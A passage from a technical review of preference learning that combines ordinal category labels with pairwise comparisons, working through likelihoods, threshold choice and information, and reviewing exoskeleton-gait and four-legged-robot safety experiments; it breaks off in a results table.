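For an inner category such as "neutral", the slope is zero in the middle of the interval and elsewhere moves the estimate towards the middle. For "good", the upper threshold is infinite, so g(z_u) = 1 and the slope is −g(z_l)/c_o. This is always negative, so the label always raises the estimate, but by less the further the utility is above the threshold.

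Take behaviours A and B again, with utilities 0.4 and 0.8, thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, and c_o = 0.5. Suppose that comparisons are half as noisy, with c_p = 0.25. The person then prefers B with probability g(0.4/0.25) = g(1.6) = 0.832. The probability that the person calls both behaviours "neutral" and also prefers B is

0.458 · 0.431 · 0.832 ≈ 0.164.

A researcher who saw only these three answers would estimate the utilities by finding the values that make the answers most probable. The two labels alone put both utilities at 0.5, the middle of the "neutral" interval. The comparison alone gives no best estimate, because a larger difference always makes the answer more probable. Together, the three answers have their highest likelihood, 0.171, at about 0.23 for A and 0.77 for B. The comparison moves the two estimates apart, and the labels limit the distance between them.

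The prior then pulls these estimates towards zero. With the prior used earlier for this pair (mean 0, variance 1 and a kernel value of 0.5), the minimum of S is at about 0.15 for A and 0.54 for B.

The curvature of S shows how tightly an answer constrains the utilities. A label adds

[g(z_u)(1 − g(z_u)) + g(z_l)(1 − g(z_l))]/c_o²

to the curvature for one behaviour. A comparison adds g(z)(1 − g(z))/c_p² to the curvature for each of its two behaviours and subtracts the same amount from the entry that links them. This entry is how a label given to B can sharpen the estimate of A. If a comparison has shown that the two are close, evidence about one is evidence about the other.

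The curvature also determines whether S is convex. Chu and Ghahramani had already proved convexity for comparisons with a normal link. Novoseller's thesis, *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2021), showed that S is convex for comparisons if (g′/g)² − g″/g is never negative, and that both the logistic and the normal link meet this condition. Adding labels keeps S convex under the logistic link, because their curvature is a sum of nonnegative terms.

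### A comparison as a label on a difference

Like a graded comparison, a plain comparison is a label on the difference d = f(B) − f(A), but with only two categories and one threshold, at zero. The label formula then gives

P(B is better) = 1 − g((0 − d)/c_p) = g(d/c_p).

The last step uses the symmetry of the logistic and normal links, for which 1 − g(−x) = g(x). The same software routine can therefore handle both category labels and comparisons. Replacing f with d in the label formulas also gives the slope and curvature for a comparison.

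The threshold is at zero because the model assumes that the order of presentation makes no difference. An exoskeleton wearer might slightly favour the current gait because it is fresher in memory. If this bias adds 0.1 units to the current gait's utility, the wearer prefers B with probability 0.881 after walking A first, but 0.769 after walking B first. A researcher who asks in both orders can estimate the threshold together with the model's other unknowns.

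The label model does not suit experiments in which people say which option is better and then, separately, how sure they are. *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) points out that an ordinal likelihood for these ratings can't be combined directly with preferences. A high rating means that the difference is large in either direction, so the rating depends on the absolute value of d, whereas an ordinal model would treat a high rating as a large positive d. The paper derives a separate likelihood for such ratings. Adding the ratings generally lowered the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.

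### What the combined answers identify

Comparisons do not determine the level of utility, as Bockenholt (2004) also pointed out in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*. Labels fix that level relative to the thresholds. Even with unlimited data of both kinds, a common shift and a common rescaling remain undetermined, as they do with labels alone, but the rescaling now includes c_p. The researcher again fixes two values by convention. For example, with the middle threshold set to 0 and c_o set to 1, the thresholds are −2, 0 and 2, the utilities are 0.8 and 1.6, and c_p is 0.5.

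After these two choices, the data determine everything else, including how noisy labels are relative to comparisons. The calculation takes three steps:

1. The labels give the difference between A and B in units of c_o. At every threshold, the logarithm of the odds ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.
2. The comparisons give the same difference in units of c_p. The logarithm of the odds that the person prefers B is ln(0.832/0.168) = 1.6.
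3. Dividing the second number by the first cancels the unknown difference and gives c_o/c_p = 1.6/0.8 = 2.

Neither category labels nor comparisons can give this ratio alone. The method needs the right link function. It also needs at least one pair with different utilities, because otherwise the last step divides zero by zero. Still, with enough labels and comparisons, one could check Li and colleagues' assumption that labels are noisier.

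With three or more behaviours, the data can also test whether labels and comparisons share one utility function. Three behaviours give three pairs, and so three new proportions, but comparisons add only one unknown, c_p. One proportion is enough to estimate c_p, and the model then predicts the other two. The log odds for every pair should be the same multiple of the utility difference that the labels imply. This would fail if, say, people labelled gaits mainly by how safe they felt but compared them mainly by comfort.

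*Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* fixes the noise, which loses nothing because the likelihood doesn't depend on the scale. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019) also fixes the noise, and represents more consistent answers by stretching the utility function and less consistent ones by shrinking it. Tucker and colleagues note that a suitable c_p depends on both the range of the utilities and how noisy the answers are. The value of c_p alone therefore doesn't tell us whether a person is careful.

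The Gaussian-process prior removes this freedom too, but not if a program minimizes S jointly over the utilities, thresholds and noise scales. Halving all of them leaves the first two terms of S unchanged and cuts the prior term to a quarter, so the program shrinks everything towards zero. Maximizing the evidence avoids this, because the evidence averages over the utilities under the prior. The prior variance must also stay fixed, because fitting it too would bring back the free scale.

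### How much each answer reveals about the difference

Fisher information measures how precisely we can estimate an unknown number from an answer. It is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the answers the person might give. With many independent answers, the variance of the best estimate is roughly one divided by the total information.

For a comparison with the logistic link, the curvature is the same whichever behaviour the person chooses. The information about the difference between A and B is

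0.832 · 0.168/0.25² ≈ 2.24.

For a label, the curvature depends on which label is given. A's four labels, from "very bad" to "good", have curvatures of 0.22, 1.07, 1.57 and 0.71. Their average, weighted by the labels' probabilities, is 1.17, and the same calculation for B gives 1.14. If we estimate the difference from one label of each, the variances add up to 1/1.17 + 1/1.14 ≈ 1.74, and the inverse of that sum is about 0.58. A single comparison gives almost four times as much information about the difference as two labels do.

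If the researcher asks each question 100 times, with independent errors and known thresholds and noise scales, the standard errors are approximately as follows.

| Quantity | 100 labels of each | 100 comparisons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of A | 0.093 | cannot be estimated | 0.072 |
| Difference between A and B | 0.132 | 0.067 | 0.060 |
| Average of A and B | 0.066 | cannot be estimated | 0.066 |

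Nearly all the information about the difference comes from the comparisons, and all the information about the average comes from the labels. Adding comparisons to the labels improves the estimate of A because B's labels then help to estimate A too.

The advantage of comparisons depends heavily on c_p. If comparisons were as noisy as labels, with c_p = 0.5, one comparison would give 0.86 units of information. At c_p = 0.71, which is √2 times c_o, it would give 0.46, less than the two labels. One comparison and the two labels would give equal information at a c_p of about 0.63.

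Which type of feedback is more informative also depends on how far apart the behaviours are. Comparisons are best at measuring small differences, but labels are better for large ones. If A were at −1 and B at 1, the person would prefer B more than 99.9% of the time, and the comparison would provide only about 0.005 units of information about the size of the difference. Two labels would still provide 0.55.

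This is a reason to ask for comparisons only where they are useful. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) studies light-field images, which record the direction of light as well as its brightness. It collects category ratings first, then comparisons only for pairs that the ratings left ambiguous. Before fitting the quality scores, it converts the ratings into comparisons too, counting a tie as half a vote for each image. The threshold likelihood makes this conversion unnecessary and keeps the information about where the categories begin and end.

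### Why two bits can be worth less than one

Li and colleagues motivated labels with the log₂(r) limit, which allows up to two bits for a label with four categories and up to one for a comparison. This seems to conflict with the calculation above, in which one comparison reveals more than two labels do.

The limits depend only on the number of possible answers. With four possible answers, an answer can carry at most two bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. But some of that information may be about the person's errors rather than the utility. The information about utility is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the utilities were known. For behaviour A, the remaining uncertainty is 1.74 bits, because the person's label varies so much from one occasion to the next. Li and colleagues used the information about utility,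 not the upper limit, to choose which gait to try next.

How much information an answer gives also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose the researcher knows that one of two behaviours has utility 0.4 and the other 0.8, and thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. Comparing them then gives 0.35 bits about which is better, while labelling one behaviour gives 0.03 bits and labelling both gives at most about 0.07.

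Now suppose the researcher knows that B is 0.4 above A, but not whether A is at 0.4 or at −2.6, and considers these equally likely. One label of A gives 0.74 bits, since "very bad" is rare in the first case and almost certain in the second. Comparing A with B gives zero bits, however many times the researcher repeats it. The researcher could not have predicted either result from the number of categories.

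### Are the answers independent?

The joint likelihood is a product only if the answers are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know the utilities, knowing the error in one answer doesn't help us predict the errors in the others. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* explicitly assumes this in one of its models, and Tucker and colleagues assume it between different kinds of feedback as well. The answers can still be strongly related, because they depend on the same utilities.

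The assumption can fail because of how the person answers, but not because each question is chosen using earlier answers. If a program picks the next gait using only the recorded answers, its choice gives no further information about the utilities, so the likelihood stays the same.

One of them is mood, since a tired person may label every gait lower than usual for a whole session. Suppose we could observe the perceived utilities behind 30 labels directly, and half the variance of their errors came from a mood that lasted the whole session. The independence assumption would then make the standard error of the average utility about four times too small, because mood doesn't average out within a session. The standard error of the difference between two gaits would be about 1.4 times too large, because a mood that affects both gaits equally cancels. Labels from one session are therefore better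 evidence about the order of the gaits than the model implies, but worse evidence about their overall level of utility. Mood doesn't affect comparisons if it is the same for both gaits. One remedy is to let the thresholds shift by a separate amount in each session, which requires data from several sessions.

The order of the gaits can also matter, since a mediocre gait may feel good after a terrible one. Li and colleagues found their users' labels very noisy and suggested that the noise may depend on earlier experience and on the order of the gaits. They proposed a further study to measure it. Random ordering would help balance out such effects, but a program that chooses gaits by how informative they are does not order them randomly.

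The assumption seems weakest for a comparison that directly follows a label, as in the exoskeleton procedure. The wearer has just decided how good the current gait was and may use the same impression to compare it with the previous one. In the extreme case, the person forms one impression of A and one of B, labels both, and then compares the same two impressions. With c_o = 0.5, even a perfect record of the impressions would contain only 0.67 units of information about the difference, but the joint likelihood with c_p = 0.25 counts 2.8 units from the two labels and the comparison. Estimating c_p from the data would give about 0.75, because such a person would prefer B only 63% of the time. The total would then be 0.99 units, which is still more than 0.67, so the posterior would still be too confident.

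Researchers can look for this problem by checking how often comparisons agree with labels. For A and B, the model with independent errors and c_p = 0.25 predicts that when the two labels differ, the comparison will favour the behaviour with the higher label 61% of the time. If a person reuses the same impressions for both tasks, the comparison would favour that behaviour every time. Collecting labels and comparisons on separate days should reduce the dependence, but exoskeleton users would have to walk every gait again.

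The independence assumption is easier to defend with many judges. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a data set of compressed videos, combines ratings with Bradley–Terry comparisons and assumes independence between viewers. Different viewers are unlikely to share a mood, though one viewer's ratings can still be related.

Turning labels into comparisons makes the comparisons dependent even if the errors in the labels were independent. *Strategy for Boosting Pair Comparison and Improving Quality Assessment Accuracy* (2020) starts from a matrix of comparisons derived from ratings and treats the two ratings in a pair as independent. This may be reasonable for any one pair, but 30 labels produce 435 pairs and each label appears in 29 of them, so one careless label distorts 29 comparisons. The likelihood of Li and colleagues counts each label only once.

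## Choosing categories and fixing thresholds in advance

Computing the joint likelihood requires values for the thresholds and the two noise scales. In the robotics work of 2020 to 2022, researchers chose these values before collecting any answers. Li and colleagues mention that the values could instead be estimated during learning, for example by maximizing the evidence, but this can take a lot of computation, especially when a behaviour has many adjustable parameters.

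Computing time seems a weak reason for fixing the thresholds in advance in this experiment. The model evidence depends only on the behaviours that the person has judged, and each wearer tried 30 gaits in the training phase, so the matrices would have had about 30 rows. The program already updated its estimates over 500 gaits on every trial. A shortage of data is probably the better reason. Thirty labels and at most 29 comparisons contain little information about three thresholds and two noise scales. They contain least about the lowest threshold, because the program is designed to avoid gaits predicted to fall below it.

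### How many categories, and in what words

Li and colleagues used five categories for simulated users and four for people. They described the four to the wearers roughly as follows.

| Label | Description |
|---|---|
| Very bad | The gait feels so unsafe or uncomfortable that the user never wants to repeat it |
| Bad | The user dislikes the gait but does not feel unsafe or uncomfortable |
| Neutral | The user neither likes nor dislikes the gait and would try it again |
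| Good | The user likes the gait and would go on walking with it for a long time |

Three of these descriptions mention what the wearer would be willing to do next. This probably makes the labels more consistent than the words alone would, because "bad" by itself doesn't specify a comparison. But the descriptions leave a gap, since a mildly uncomfortable gait that the wearer would still repeat is neither "very bad" nor "bad" as defined. Wearers may label such a gait differently, which would put their lowest thresholds in different places.

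More categories could yield more information per answer, but Li and colleagues argued that they would also make the task mentally harder and the labels less reliable. In the threshold model, if behaviour A has utility 0.4, the thresholds are −1, 0 and 1, and the label noise scale c_o is 0.5, one label carries 1.17 units of Fisher information about A's utility. An infinitely fine scale, on which the person reports the perceived utility itself, would carry 1/(3c_o²) = 1.33 units. Extra categories could therefore add at most 14% in this example, and they would add nothing if they also raised the noise scale by 7%.

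More categories would help a lot if the person were very consistent. At a noise scale of 0.1, the four categories capture only about 6% of the information in the perceived utility, because A nearly always gets the label "neutral". The right number of categories depends on how wide they are compared with the noise, so a researcher who expects erratic labels should offer few.

Csomay-Shanklin, Tucker and colleagues followed this reasoning in *Learning Controller Gains on Bipedal Walking Robots via User Preferences* (2021). They had operators judge two-legged robots while a program tuned their controllers. Because they expected noisy labels, they offered only "very bad", "neutral" and "very good". The wording of these labels should also move the thresholds. An operator who finds a walk fairly good has to choose between "neutral" and "very good", and will probably choose "neutral" more often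 than if the top label were "good".

In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) used two categories, "unsafe" and "safe", when tuning a four-legged robot's obstacle avoidance. The labels described safety and the comparisons described performance, but they fitted one utility function to both, on the grounds that people always consider unsafe actions worse than safe ones. That holds only if people keep safety in mind when they compare. In their simulation, one cautious setting kept the robot safe but stopped it from making progress towards its goal. A person who compared on performance alone might prefer a setting that reached the goal after a near miss, and this comparison would contradict the two settings' safety labels.

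### Thresholds and the scale of the prior

Cosner and colleagues set their single threshold at 0. Li and colleagues give their threshold values in the accompanying code rather than in the paper. According to the POLAR documentation, the user supplies the number of categories, the variance of the prior and a noise scale for each kind of feedback. The toolbox then sets the boundary between the categories to avoid and the rest, which is described in the documentation as an arbitrary utility threshold. However, Tucker and colleagues say in their paper that the user selects this boundary. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues also call their thresholds arbitrary.

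The choice of thresholds is only partly arbitrary, because the prior's mean and variance already set the zero and the unit of the utility scale. Setting a threshold on that scale therefore implies a prediction about how often the person will use each label.

For example, suppose that each utility has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ignore label noise. With thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, we would expect 16% of gaits to be "very bad", 34% "bad", 34% "neutral" and 16% "good". If the prior's standard deviation is 3, the same thresholds give 37%, 13%, 13% and 37%. If it is 0.25, only about 3 in 100,000 gaits are "good". A published threshold is therefore of little use to another researcher without the variance of the prior.

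Without label noise, the four labels are equally likely under the standard normal prior if the thresholds are at its quartiles, near −0.67, 0 and 0.67. With the logistic link and a noise scale of 0.5, these thresholds give the two outer labels about 30% each and the two inner labels about 20% each, because the noise spreads the perceived utilities more widely than the utilities themselves. Equal shares would then need thresholds near −0.89, 0 and 0.89.

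These thresholds don't make anyone use the labels equally often. They only assume it, and with Li and colleagues' wording there is no particular reason to expect a quarter of gaits to be so bad that the wearer would never repeat them. A researcher with a better guess can use it directly:

1. Write down the expected share of each label, for example 10% "very bad", 30% "bad", 40% "neutral" and 20% "good".
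2. Add the shares up from the bottom, which gives 10%, 40% and 80% at the three thresholds.
3. Find the points of the standard normal distribution below which these shares lie: −1.28, −0.25 and 0.84.
4. Multiply by √(s² + c_o²), where s is the prior's standard deviation. This allows for label noise and is exact for the normal link.

With s = 1 and c_o = 0.5, the thresholds are −1.43, −0.28 and 0.94. The shares should refer to behaviours picked at random. A program that steers away from bad gaits will collect few "very bad" labels even if such gaits are common. (Some later work on deep reinforcement learning sets the thresholds from the label counts themselves.)

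A threshold at the prior mean, such as the one Cosner and colleagues used, is the only kind whose meaning doesn't depend on the prior's spread. Choosing it still means making the strong assumption that any untried setting has an even chance of being unsafe. If 90% of the settings were safe, the matching threshold would be 1.28 prior standard deviations below the mean.

### When the program acts on the threshold

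The lowest threshold matters more than the others in these experiments because the program uses it to decide what to try next. In Li and colleagues' rule, a gait is eligible if

μ + λσ > b_1,

where μ and σ are the current mean and standard deviation of the gait's estimated utility and λ sets how cautious the program is. Rearranging gives (μ − b_1)/σ > −λ. Under the normal approximation to the posterior, this means that the estimated chance of the gait being above the threshold must exceed Φ(−λ).

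The exoskeleton experiment used λ = 0.45, so a gait stayed eligible as long as the model gave it at least a 33% chance of being better than "very bad". Cosner and colleagues chose a more cautious value, −0.5, which requires a 69% chance of being safe. Under their prior, an untried setting has only a 50% chance of being safe, so after the first random trials the program could pick a new setting only if it resembled ones the person had judged favourably.

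These percentages depend on the threshold being accurate. If the wearer's lowest threshold is at −1 but the researcher sets it at −0.5, the standard normal prior puts 31% of untried gaits below it instead of 16%. In a one-dimensional illustration, Li and colleagues drew the simulated user's true lowest threshold and the program's assumed one as separate lines. The program stopped sampling where its upper estimate fell below the assumed line, regardless of the true one. The assumed threshold therefore affects safety as well as the statistics, and there is a case for erring high when a bad gait could hurt someone.

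### What a misplaced threshold does to the estimates

Suppose the person's top threshold is at 1, but the researcher sets it at 0.5 and sets the other thresholds and the noise scale correctly. The model's probability that A gets the label "neutral" then falls from 0.458 to 0.240, and its probability of "good" rises from 0.231 to 0.450.

The label "neutral" now covers a narrower interval, from 0 to 0.5. The utility that best explains one such label is the interval's midpoint, which falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The label "good" also becomes weaker evidence of high utility, because under the model an item with a utility of only 0.5 would receive it half the time. With a standard normal prior, the best estimate after one "neutral" label falls from 0.31 to 0.16, and after one "good" label from 1.00 to 0.75.

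More labels from the same person don't remove the error. The table shows where the estimates for A and B settle when there are so many answers that the prior no longer matters. The last row adds one comparison for every label of A and every label of B, using the correct comparison noise scale of 0.25.

| | A | B | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utilities | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
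| Labels with the wrong threshold | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| The same labels plus comparisons | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The comparisons restore most of the gap, and a larger share of them would bring it closer to 0.40. They don't raise the average, which stays far too low, because they depend only on the gap.

Wrong thresholds could stretch or shrink the estimated distance between A and B here, but they could not reverse the order. When one person labels each behaviour enough times by a consistent standard, the better behaviour still gets higher labels more often. The order can come out wrong when there are few labels, or when the standard behind the labels changes from one behaviour to the next. Pairwise comparisons help in both cases.

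Comparisons can correct the spacing only if their own noise scale is right. If the researcher had set it at 0.5 instead of 0.25, the same choices would imply a gap of 0.80. Robotics researchers fixed this number in advance too. Li and colleagues varied the noise in their robustness test, giving simulated users a label noise of 0.1 to 0.3 and a comparison noise of 0.02 to 0.06, so labels were five times as noisy as comparisons at both ends of the range. A similar test that moved the assumed thresholds away from the true ones would show how much misplacement affects learning in practice. It should be easy to run, since POLAR's model of a simulated user already has true thresholds.

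Comparisons cannot correct the level, so a researcher who needs to know which gaits a wearer would refuse to repeat must learn this from labels and get their wording and the lowest threshold right.

### Thresholds that differ between people

Suppose two people assign the same utilities to A and B, but one has thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, while the other is stricter and has them at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If the lenient person labels A and the strict one labels B, A gets "good" 23% of the time and B gets it 20% of the time. A researcher who pools the labels under one set of thresholds would conclude that A is slightly better. But in a direct comparison, with a noise scale of 0.25, either person would prefer B 83% of the time.

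One remedy is to give each person their own thresholds. The simplest version adds one number per person, which shifts all of that person's thresholds together. The shift is easy to estimate if both people label the same behaviour. At every threshold, the strict person's log odds of giving a label at or below it are higher by 0.5/0.5 = 1, and multiplying this difference by the noise scale of 0.5 gives the shift of 0.5.

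If the two people label different behaviours, labels alone can't show whether one person is stricter or was just shown worse behaviours. Telling these apart requires comparisons between the two sets of behaviours. For example, if the lenient person's labels put A 0.6 below their top threshold, the strict person's labels put B 0.7 below theirs, and comparisons put B 0.4 above A, then the strict person's top threshold must be 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.5 higher.

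Separate thresholds for each person are hard to estimate from only a few labels. A common compromise assumes that the shifts vary around zero with some standard deviation τ, and multiplies each person's estimated shift by τ²/(τ² + e²), where e is the standard error of that estimate. This pulls the estimate towards zero, and the pull weakens as labels accumulate. With τ = 0.5 and behaviours like A whose utilities are already known, the estimate keeps about 75% of its size after ten labels and about 97% after a hundred. The strict person's thresholds therefore start near the average and move towards the values that person's own labels suggest.

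The exoskeleton study is a harder case because each wearer also has a separate utility function, and only the zero-mean prior distinguishes a strict wearer from one who generally dislikes the gaits. Using the same thresholds for every wearer then amounts to assuming that each would find the same share of gaits "very bad". That is doubtful when one wearer has long experience with the exoskeleton and another has never worn it.

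### Thresholds that drift

One person's standards can also change during a session. If the top threshold rises from 1 to 1.5 over 30 gaits, the chance that A gets the label "good" falls from 23% to 10%. A model with fixed thresholds would attribute the fall to the gaits and underrate those the person tried late in the session.

The *Tutorial* on preferential optimization from Optuna, a program that tunes settings, recommends comparisons for this reason and claims that they significantly reduce fluctuations in evaluators' criteria. This is a developer's claim rather than an experimental result, but it follows from the threshold model, in which comparisons don't depend on the thresholds. But a change in what the person values, such as caring more about comfort as they tire, would affect comparisons too.

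A model can allow for drift by shifting the thresholds by a small random amount after each trial. Steps with a standard deviation of 0.1 add up to a typical shift of about 0.55 after 30 trials. Comparisons between consecutive gaits help separate drift from real differences. If the labels get steadily worse while the comparisons show no decline, the thresholds have probably moved.

Anchoring examples address the problem during data collection. Before the session, the researcher can show the person a clear example of each category, so that the first real labels don't depend on which behaviours happened to come first. During the session, the researcher can repeat a reference behaviour several times and see whether its label changes. For a language model, the repeats add a little reading time. For an exoskeleton, they would take up nearly half of a 30-gait session, because with a noise scale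 of 0.5 it takes about 14 labels of a gait like A to measure a shift to within a standard error of 0.25. The person may also recognise the reference gait and repeat the earlier label from memory, which would hide the drift.

### A prior on the thresholds

Fixing a threshold gives it a prior of zero width, which data cannot move. A researcher who is unsure about a threshold could instead give it a prior with some spread. Suppose the prior for the top threshold has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the true value is 1. If A's utility, the other thresholds and the noise scale were known, ten labels of A would move the estimate to roughly 0.84 on average, about two-thirds of the way to the true value. The estimate would move less if the utilities were unknown.

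The extra computing needed to account for uncertain thresholds can be modest. Instead of estimating every threshold separately, one can let a single shift move all of them, try five values of it, fit the utilities for each, and average the five results, weighted by how well each value explains the answers. This takes five times the computing of a fixed-threshold model. It also carries the uncertainty about the thresholds into the program's decisions, so a threshold fixed before the first trial no longer makes a gait near the boundary of "very bad" look safer than it is. Developers of reward models for language models have enough data to learn the thresholds by gradient descent along with the model's other parameters.

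## 2020–2022: tests with simulated users, exoskeletons and legged robots

With fixed thresholds and the joint likelihood, a researcher can estimate utilities from a set of answers, but still has to decide which behaviours the person should try, and the best choice depends on the goal. It makes sense to test mostly promising gaits when looking for one user's favourite, but learning how comfort depends on step length, for example, requires testing mediocre gaits as well. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had already written programs that search for a favourite gait. Li and colleagues designed ROIAL (Region of Interest Active Learning) to map a user's utilities across all gaits except the very bad ones.

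### How ROIAL chooses the next gait

The program starts with a random gait, which the user labels. Every later trial follows the same steps:

1. Update the posterior with all the answers so far.
2. Draw a random subset of the candidate gaits.
3. Keep the gaits in the subset whose upper confidence bound, μ + λσ, is above the lowest threshold b_1.
4. Among these, choose the gait whose label and comparison should give the most information about the utilities.
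5. Have the user walk with it, label it and, if they wish, compare it with the previous gait.

For step 4, let y be the label the user will give and s the outcome of the comparison. The expected information is

H(y, s) − average of H(y, s | f),

where H is the entropy, a measure in bits of how hard the answers are to predict. As before, subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty that comes from the user's own errors. The program estimates both terms from utility functions drawn at random from the posterior.

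For example, suppose the user has just walked with gait A, which has a known utility of 0.4. The thresholds are −1, 0 and 1, and the noise scales are 0.5 for labels and 0.25 for comparisons. Gait C resembles gaits the user has tried, and under the model its utility is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. Gait D is unlike any of them, and its utility is equally likely to be −0.6 or 1.4.

| Candidate | Uncertainty about the answers | Part due to the user's noise | Expected information |
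|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.61 bits | 2.49 bits | 0.12 bits |
| D | 2.46 bits | 1.54 bits | 0.92 bits |

The answers about C are slightly harder to predict, but only because C feels so much like A that the user would struggle to compare them. A program that chose the least predictable answers would pick C and learn very little, whereas ROIAL would pick D. According to Li and colleagues, subtracting the second term also makes the questions easier for the user, since it favours gaits the user has a clear opinion about.

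The filter in step 3 can prevent this choice when λ is very low. D's estimated utility has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, so D stays eligible only while λ is above −1.4. C, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, stays eligible while λ is above −8. A lower, more cautious λ therefore tends to remove the most informative gaits first.

The program plans only one trial ahead. Finding the best sequence of 30 gaits is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method is known. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing one step at a time needed about as little data as the best methods available.

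### Tests with simulated users

Li and colleagues first tested ROIAL on simulated users with known utilities. These utilities came either from Hartmann-3, a standard three-variable test function with several peaks, or from one of 50 random functions drawn from a Gaussian process over a grid of 8,000 behaviours. The simulated users labelled behaviours in five categories. To measure progress, the researchers picked 1,000 random behaviours and had the model predict each one's label and the preferred behaviour in each consecutive pair. The label error was the average number of categories by which a prediction missed.

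With a random subset of only five candidates per trial in step 2, the program learned almost as well as when it considered every behaviour. A subset this small can work because the most informative of five random candidates is, on average, more informative than about five-sixths of all behaviours.

Lowering λ made the program try fewer behaviours in the lowest category. Li and colleagues compared λ = −0.45 with λ = ∞, which makes every behaviour eligible. Outside the lowest category, where accuracy mattered, the cautious setting predicted preferences about as well and labels slightly better, probably because the program could use the saved trials on the remaining behaviours. Most predicted labels were correct or one category off, and accuracy improved between trial 80 and trial 240.

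In the robustness test, the program learned more slowly from noisier users, but it still learned.

These simulations show that the method can recover utilities when its assumptions are true. The simulated users answered using the same threshold and comparison formulas that the program used to interpret their answers, and the 50 random functions came from the kind of prior that the program assumes. The simulated users also didn't get tired or become stricter over time. The Hartmann-3 test is somewhat harder because that function was not designed to suit a Gaussian process, but its simulated users followed the same formulas.

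### Three people in an exoskeleton

The human trial used Atalante, an exoskeleton that Wandercraft developed to help people with complete paralysis of the legs walk. It has 12 motorised joints and needs no crutches. Three people without disabilities took part. Two had experience with the exoskeleton, one somewhat more than the other, and the third had never worn it.

The gaits differed in step length, step duration, pelvis roll (sideways tilt) and pelvis pitch (forward or backward tilt). Li and colleagues explain on their project page that they chose the first three because six users in an earlier experiment had most often suggested changing them. They added pelvis pitch to study how it interacts with roll. The four parameters had 10, 7, 5 and 5 possible values, which gave 1,750 candidate gaits, and the program drew 500 of these at random on each trial.

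Each person walked with 30 gaits for training and 10 for validation, without being told when validation began. They labelled all 40 gaits in four categories, from "very bad" to "good". Comparing each gait with the previous one was optional. If users skipped the comparison mostly when two gaits felt alike, most of the skipped comparisons were effectively ties, and the model could not learn from them.

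Training covered less than 2% of the gaits. For validation, the researchers chose new gaits, including at least two that the model predicted to be "bad", two "neutral" and two "good", and drew the other four at random. They left out gaits predicted to be "very bad" to spare the users, so the validation couldn't show whether the program had wrongly avoided gaits that a user would have liked.

Li and colleagues report that most predictions were within one category of the user's label. This is a weak result on its own, because two people picking independently at random from three categories would land within one category of each other in 7 of 9 cases, or 78% of the time. Always predicting "neutral" would do even better, since it is within one category of every label except "very bad".

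The three users gave 30 validation labels. Random guessing at the 78% rate would put about 23 of them within one category. Guessing would become an unlikely explanation only if at least 28 were within one category, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Exact matches are a stricter test, because random guesses among three categories match only a third of the time. Li and colleagues also report a reliable correlation between predicted and actual labels, which a constant prediction of "neutral" could not produce.

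All three users disliked gaits with the lowest values of both pelvis roll and pelvis pitch, but their utilities for step length and step duration differed. Li and colleagues then measured each parameter's influence on the fitted utilities using permutation importance, which involves shuffling one parameter's values among the gaits and recording how much the model's predictions worsen.

| User | Step length | Step duration | Pelvis roll | Pelvis pitch |
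|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most experienced | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Second most experienced | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| New to the exoskeleton | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Li and colleagues suggest that experienced users may care most about step duration and pelvis roll, while a new user may care most about pitch. The results fit this idea, but the study had only one new user, so the difference could also come from that person's body or taste rather than inexperience. The researchers say that firm conclusions would require larger trials with people whose legs are completely paralyzed.

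Li and colleagues highlight simulations with λ = −0.45 but report λ = +0.45 for the human trial. With the negative value, a gait passes only if it has at least a 67% chance of being better than "very bad", compared with 33% in the trial. The change could be deliberate, since they call their rule optimistic, or one of the signs could be a misprint. If the signs are right, the highlighted simulations don't show how often the trial's setting would expose users to very bad gaits, only that it would do so more often than the more cautious λ = −0.45.

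### Safety labels for a four-legged robot

Cosner and colleagues used labels for the other goal, finding the best setting. They added the labels "safe" and "unsafe" to LineCoSpar, an earlier program that learns from comparisons, and named the result SA-LineCoSpar, for "safety-aware".

In each round, the program draws a random line through the best setting found so far. It considers only settings near this line and those already tried, which keeps the computation small even with many parameters. Next, it removes candidates that fail ROIAL's confidence rule, using the boundary between "unsafe" and "safe" as the threshold. Finally, it uses Thompson sampling, drawing a utility function at random from the posterior and testing the candidate that scores highest on it. The chance of testing a candidate is therefore about equal to the probability that it is the best one. The draws vary widely at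 first, which makes the program explore, but mostly agree in later rounds.

The researchers compared the two programs over 50 runs on artificial utilities drawn from the prior. SA-LineCoSpar tried fewer unsafe settings, and its estimate of the best setting was nearly as accurate. Lower values of λ reduced the unsafe trials further, so the confidence rule must account for at least part of the improvement. The labels may also have helped by making the estimated utilities more accurate.

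The physical test used the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, which had to walk between obstacles to a goal. A safety filter adjusted the robot's speed and turning as little as possible while limiting how fast it could approach an obstacle. The filter had four adjustable parameters. Raising α let the robot approach faster. Raising φ widened the safety margin to allow for imperfect tracking of the commands, and raising a or b widened it to allow for errors in the measured obstacle positions. The search covered 13,310 combinations of these parameters.

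The program tested three settings per round. It ran first in simulation, where the researchers shifted the measured obstacle positions by 10 centimetres to imitate faulty perception, then on the real robot in a laboratory, and finally on grass. Each stage on the real robot ended when the user was satisfied.

| Stage | Settings tested | Preferred α | Preferred φ | Preferred a | Preferred b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
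| Simulation | 90 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
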